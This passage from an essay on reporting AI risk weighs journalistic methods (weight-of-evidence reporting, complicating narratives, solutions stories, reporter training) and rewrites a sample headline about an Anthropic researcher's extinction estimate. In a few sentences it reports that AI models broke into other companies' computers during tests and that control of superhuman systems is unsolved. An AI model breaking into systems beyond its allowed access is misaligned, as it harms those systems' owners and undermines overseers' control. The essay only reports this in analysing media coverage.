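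The list also reflects the AI of 2022. Pitfall 4 is that comparing AI with people's skills hides how narrow AI tools are, but they are much less narrow now. To illustrate pitfall 7, unjustified claims about progress, Kapoor and Narayanan chose a 2021 New York Times prediction that clumsy chatbots would eventually become "truly conversational". The prediction came true with ChatGPT within weeks of the checklist's publication. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that they objected to the lack of evidence, which the prediction's success doesn't supply. The checklist does help reporters notice unsupported claims, but a reporter who applied pitfall 7 strictly would have cut one of the more useful sentences in the article.

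It is also unclear how much the list has improved journalism. The handbook *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, written for teaching journalists, reprints it, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit* recommends it, but this shows only that people who teach journalists find it helpful. A fair test would be to give the list to half the reporters in a newsroom and, a few months later, have someone who didn't know who had received it compare the two groups' articles.

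### Telling readers where experts stand

In 2005, Sharon Dunwoody, a journalism researcher at the University of Wisconsin, proposed weight-of-evidence reporting as an answer to false balance. A journalist finds out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tells readers, while still quoting people who disagree. She doesn't have to decide which expert is right. A reporter covering AI could follow this approach by adding a sentence on what surveys of researchers have found.

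Christopher Clarke and three colleagues tested the idea in 2015 with the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Their articles presented both sides, and some also explained which side the evidence supported. That information made readers less likely to think scientists were divided, which made them more certain that vaccines were safe. The Northwestern University research on climate coverage had similar results.

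The way journalists show the weight of opinion seems to matter. In 2020 Philipp Schmid, Marius Schwarzer and Cornelia Betsch published three experiments in which nearly 900 people watched a television discussion about vaccination. Warning viewers beforehand about false balance reduced the damage done by opponents of the science, but inviting more defenders than opponents did not. The participants were mostly students, who may find such a warning easier to use than other viewers would.

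This suggests that booking three moderate researchers alongside one who expects extinction isn't enough to fix an AI debate, and that the presenter also has to say how unusual that view is. Even then, viewers may still overestimate the disagreement somewhat, as Koehler's participants did with economists while the exact figures were in front of them.

This method is hard to apply to AI. On vaccines and climate change, experts overwhelmingly agree and the evidence is strong, so a reporter can tell readers in one sentence both what experts think and what is true. On extinction from AI, a reporter can describe only a wide range of opinions, and the middle of that range may be wrong. The method is easier to use on narrower questions, such as whether AI safety research deserves higher priority, on which most researchers in the 2023 survey agreed.

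In five experiments published in 2020, one of them on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues found that giving a numerical range around a figure lowered people's trust in it only slightly. A vague statement that the figure was uncertain lowered trust more. These results may reassure editors who fear that readers will lose confidence in a newspaper that admits experts are unsure. But the experiments used figures for things statisticians can count, such as unemployment. Researchers should also test how readers respond to a range of 1 to 20 per cent for the chance of humanity ending, because they may react very differently.

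### More than two sides

Weight-of-evidence reporting corrects what readers believe about experts. It does nothing about hostility, the harm with the most evidence in the American experiments on political news. The American journalist Amanda Ripley tried to address hostility in her 2018 essay "Complicating the Narratives", which she wrote for the Solutions Journalism Network after interviewing mediators, psychologists and others who work with conflict.

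Ripley argues that people in a bitter dispute stop being curious, and that journalists make this worse by cutting out whatever doesn't fit either side. She recommends that they keep the contradictions, widen the story beyond the immediate quarrel, ask people about the experiences behind their opinions, and check that they have understood the answers. A reporter might ask an AI researcher which part of an opponent's case is hardest to dismiss, or what both camps get wrong, instead of asking for a response to the opponent's attack.

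Much of Ripley's case rests on work at Columbia University, where the psychologist Peter Coleman pairs people who disagree about issues such as abortion and asks them to talk. Beforehand, some pairs read an article that sets out two opposing sides. Others read one with much the same information, arranged to show that the problem has many parts. Ripley says that people who had read the more complex article asked more questions, had better ideas and left more satisfied, while those who had read about two sides more often got stuck in negative feelings. Katharina Kugler and Coleman published similar research in 2020.

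This is encouraging, but a conversation in a laboratory isn't much like reading the news. Coleman's participants had to talk to someone who disagreed with them, and a complex article gave them more to talk about. People often read about AI alone and can stop at any moment. The participants also held strong views on familiar moral issues, while many readers have no firm position on AI. More detail doesn't always bring people closer, either. In the nanotechnology experiment, balanced information divided people by their values.

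Complex coverage can also help people avoid blame. If a company skips a safety test, a reporter who explores everyone's motives and the pressures on the industry may obscure the fact that it skipped the test. Gebru and other critics of present harms could reasonably say that the public needs reporters to investigate what executives do more than to explain how they feel. Ripley's method makes most sense for disputes over values or uncertain forecasts, and least sense when a reporter has found clear wrongdoing.

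It does fit what Americans say about AI. Most see both risks and benefits, so a reporter looking for people with mixed feelings, like the science teacher in Utah, will find plenty.

### Stories about responses

The Solutions Journalism Network, which published Ripley's essay, mainly promotes stories about how people respond to problems. Such a story should describe a response, give evidence of its results, explain its limits, and draw lessons that others can use. Constructive journalism, which the Constructive Institute in Denmark promotes, is broader and also includes more nuance and calmer debate. Neither is meant to be cheerful news, and a solutions story can be about a response that failed.

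Experiments suggest that stories about solutions improve readers' mood. Karen McIntyre, an American journalism researcher, found that people who read about an effective solution to a social problem felt less negative and liked the article more than those who read about no solution or one that didn't work. But they were no more willing to act on the problem. In later experiments by Denise Baden, McIntyre and Fabian Homberg, stories told as catastrophes made people feel worse and less inclined to act, while stories about solutions did the reverse. These were stated intentions, though, which are often a poor guide to what people do.

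There is less evidence that people learn more from solutions stories. In a 2014 study by Alexander Curry and Keith Hammonds, readers of these stories were more likely to say they felt better informed. But people can feel informed without having learned anything, and a story with a satisfying ending might encourage that. Neither McIntyre's own experiments nor those with Baden and Homberg measured whether people on opposite sides moved closer together, so the idea that solutions stories reduce polarisation is a guess based on their effect on mood.

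Reporters can investigate some responses to AI risk, such as the tighter controls OpenAI introduced after its training pause in August 2026. A solutions reporter would ask what the controls are, whether anyone outside the company has tested them, and what they failed to catch. The resulting story would be more useful than another forecast, and it would cover something people have done.

This format doesn't suit the hardest part of the subject, which is controlling a system much more capable than humans. Nobody has shown that they can do this, so there are no results to report. A newspaper that still wanted a solution might present a company's research plan as one, repeating the credulity that Kapoor and Narayanan complain about. And if the danger is as great as Hubinger thinks, making readers feel better about it is not obviously good.

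### Training the people who write the stories

Most of these methods need a reporter who knows the subject. The Council for the Advancement of Science Writing describes one example, an investigation of a hospital program for detecting sepsis. The program's maker, Epic, advertised an accuracy score of 0.76 to 0.88, but a 2021 study of nearly 30,000 patients found a score of 0.63. A reporter who didn't know that random guessing would score 0.5 might think 0.63 was respectable.

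One remedy is to assign a reporter to cover AI full-time. Another is to train reporters and editors. The Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that funds journalism, runs courses for both and supports fellows who investigate AI. Training editors is sensible because they choose the stories and often approve the headlines, so a well-trained reporter can't prevent every exaggeration alone.

In the Pulitzer Center's guide *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence*, Hilke Schellmann, Ari Sen and Sayash Kapoor urge reporters to resist hype, question the data and look into companies' labour practices (summarised in Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*). Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher they interviewed, complained that reporters tend to repeat whatever a model's producer tells them.

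Garance Burke, the investigative journalist who led the work on AP's first AI guidance, thinks reporters sometimes find AI more intimidating than they should. She told the Reuters Institute that they should ask ordinary journalistic questions, such as whether a system works, who makes money from it and whom it may harm. The guidance also advised reporters not to neglect current concerns by focusing entirely on far-off futures. This was reasonable, but a reporter who followed it too eagerly might have been slow to take AI agents seriously.

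A problem with all such training is that somebody has to decide what reporters should learn. Reporters trained mainly on present harms will ask different questions from those trained mainly on loss of control, and the dispute over who funds AI journalism shows how quickly people suspect bias. Specialist reporters may also come to depend on companies for access, or to share the assumptions of the researchers they talk to every week. Offering both kinds of training would help, as would teaching skills that are useful whatever the danger, such as reading a safety test and finding an independent expert.

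Training should make it easier to write accurate stories, but it may not make them less polarised, since the most serious Dutch newspaper in Semetko and Valkenburg's study had the highest conflict score. When a course has more applicants than places, organisers could test the effect of training at little extra cost by choosing participants by lottery and comparing how the accepted and rejected reporters covered the next big AI story.

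### One warning, rewritten

Suppose a newspaper in September 2026 had begun its report on Anthropic's worried researchers like this:

> **"It could kill us all": AI insiders sound the alarm as tech giants race ahead**
>
> Artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity within years, insiders at one of the world's leading AI companies have warned, in a stark message that critics immediately dismissed as scaremongering.

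This version is invented, though nothing in it is plainly false. Here is another opening for the same story:

> **AI safety researcher puts risk of human extinction above 10%, but calls today's models low-risk**
>
> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally judges the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade to be more than 10 per cent. Hubinger is concerned about future systems that might improve themselves, which Anthropic does not yet have a plan to control. This summer, AI models broke into other companies' computers during tests in which their makers had made serious mistakes. In a 2023 survey of researchers, half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 per cent or less, and about a quarter put it at 20 per cent or more. The White House is preparing voluntary safety reviews, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants a law to pause development.

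The rewrite replaces "could" with a number and gives the number's source. It also explains that the warning depends on AI systems beginning to improve themselves. It includes the break-ins as evidence that companies can lose control of their models, but adds that people's mistakes contributed. The survey result shows how opinion is spread, and the last sentence tells voters what politicians are deciding. The rewrite leaves out the anonymous critics because they added only a quarrel.

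Both headlines have 15 words, so lack of space doesn't explain what the first one leaves out. But the rewritten opening paragraph is about four times as long as the original, and many editors would move the survey or the politics further down, where fewer people would see them. If there were room for only one addition, the condition would be a good choice, because without it people may think the chatbot on their phone is about to kill them.

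The rewrite also has weaknesses that more space wouldn't fix. Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, while the survey question had no deadline, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The survey was also three years old by then, and researchers may have changed their minds after the break-ins. Hubinger's figure looks high next to the survey's 5 per cent but might have looked ordinary next to a different survey's result, so the reporter's choice of survey would influence readers without their noticing.

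The new version might not calm readers either, since a precise figure from a named researcher may be more frightening than a vague warning from "insiders". But someone who reads only the headline might remember "low-risk" and stop worrying, which would be seriously harmful if Hubinger is right. Campaigners who want action before more capable systems arrive could fairly object that nuance takes time to absorb and gives politicians reasons to wait.

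The newspaper might also lose readers, although the rewrite keeps the subject that attracts them, and fear words slightly reduced clicks in the Upworthy experiments. An editor could measure this by showing visitors one of the two versions at random and asking some of them afterwards what AI researchers think. For example, 10,000 people might open the alarming version, and 2,000 of them might then describe expert opinion roughly correctly. If only 7,000 opened the rewrite but 2,800 of them could do the same, the newspaper would have lost 3,000 readers and informed 800 more people. The editor would still have to decide whether that was worth the lost advertising revenue.
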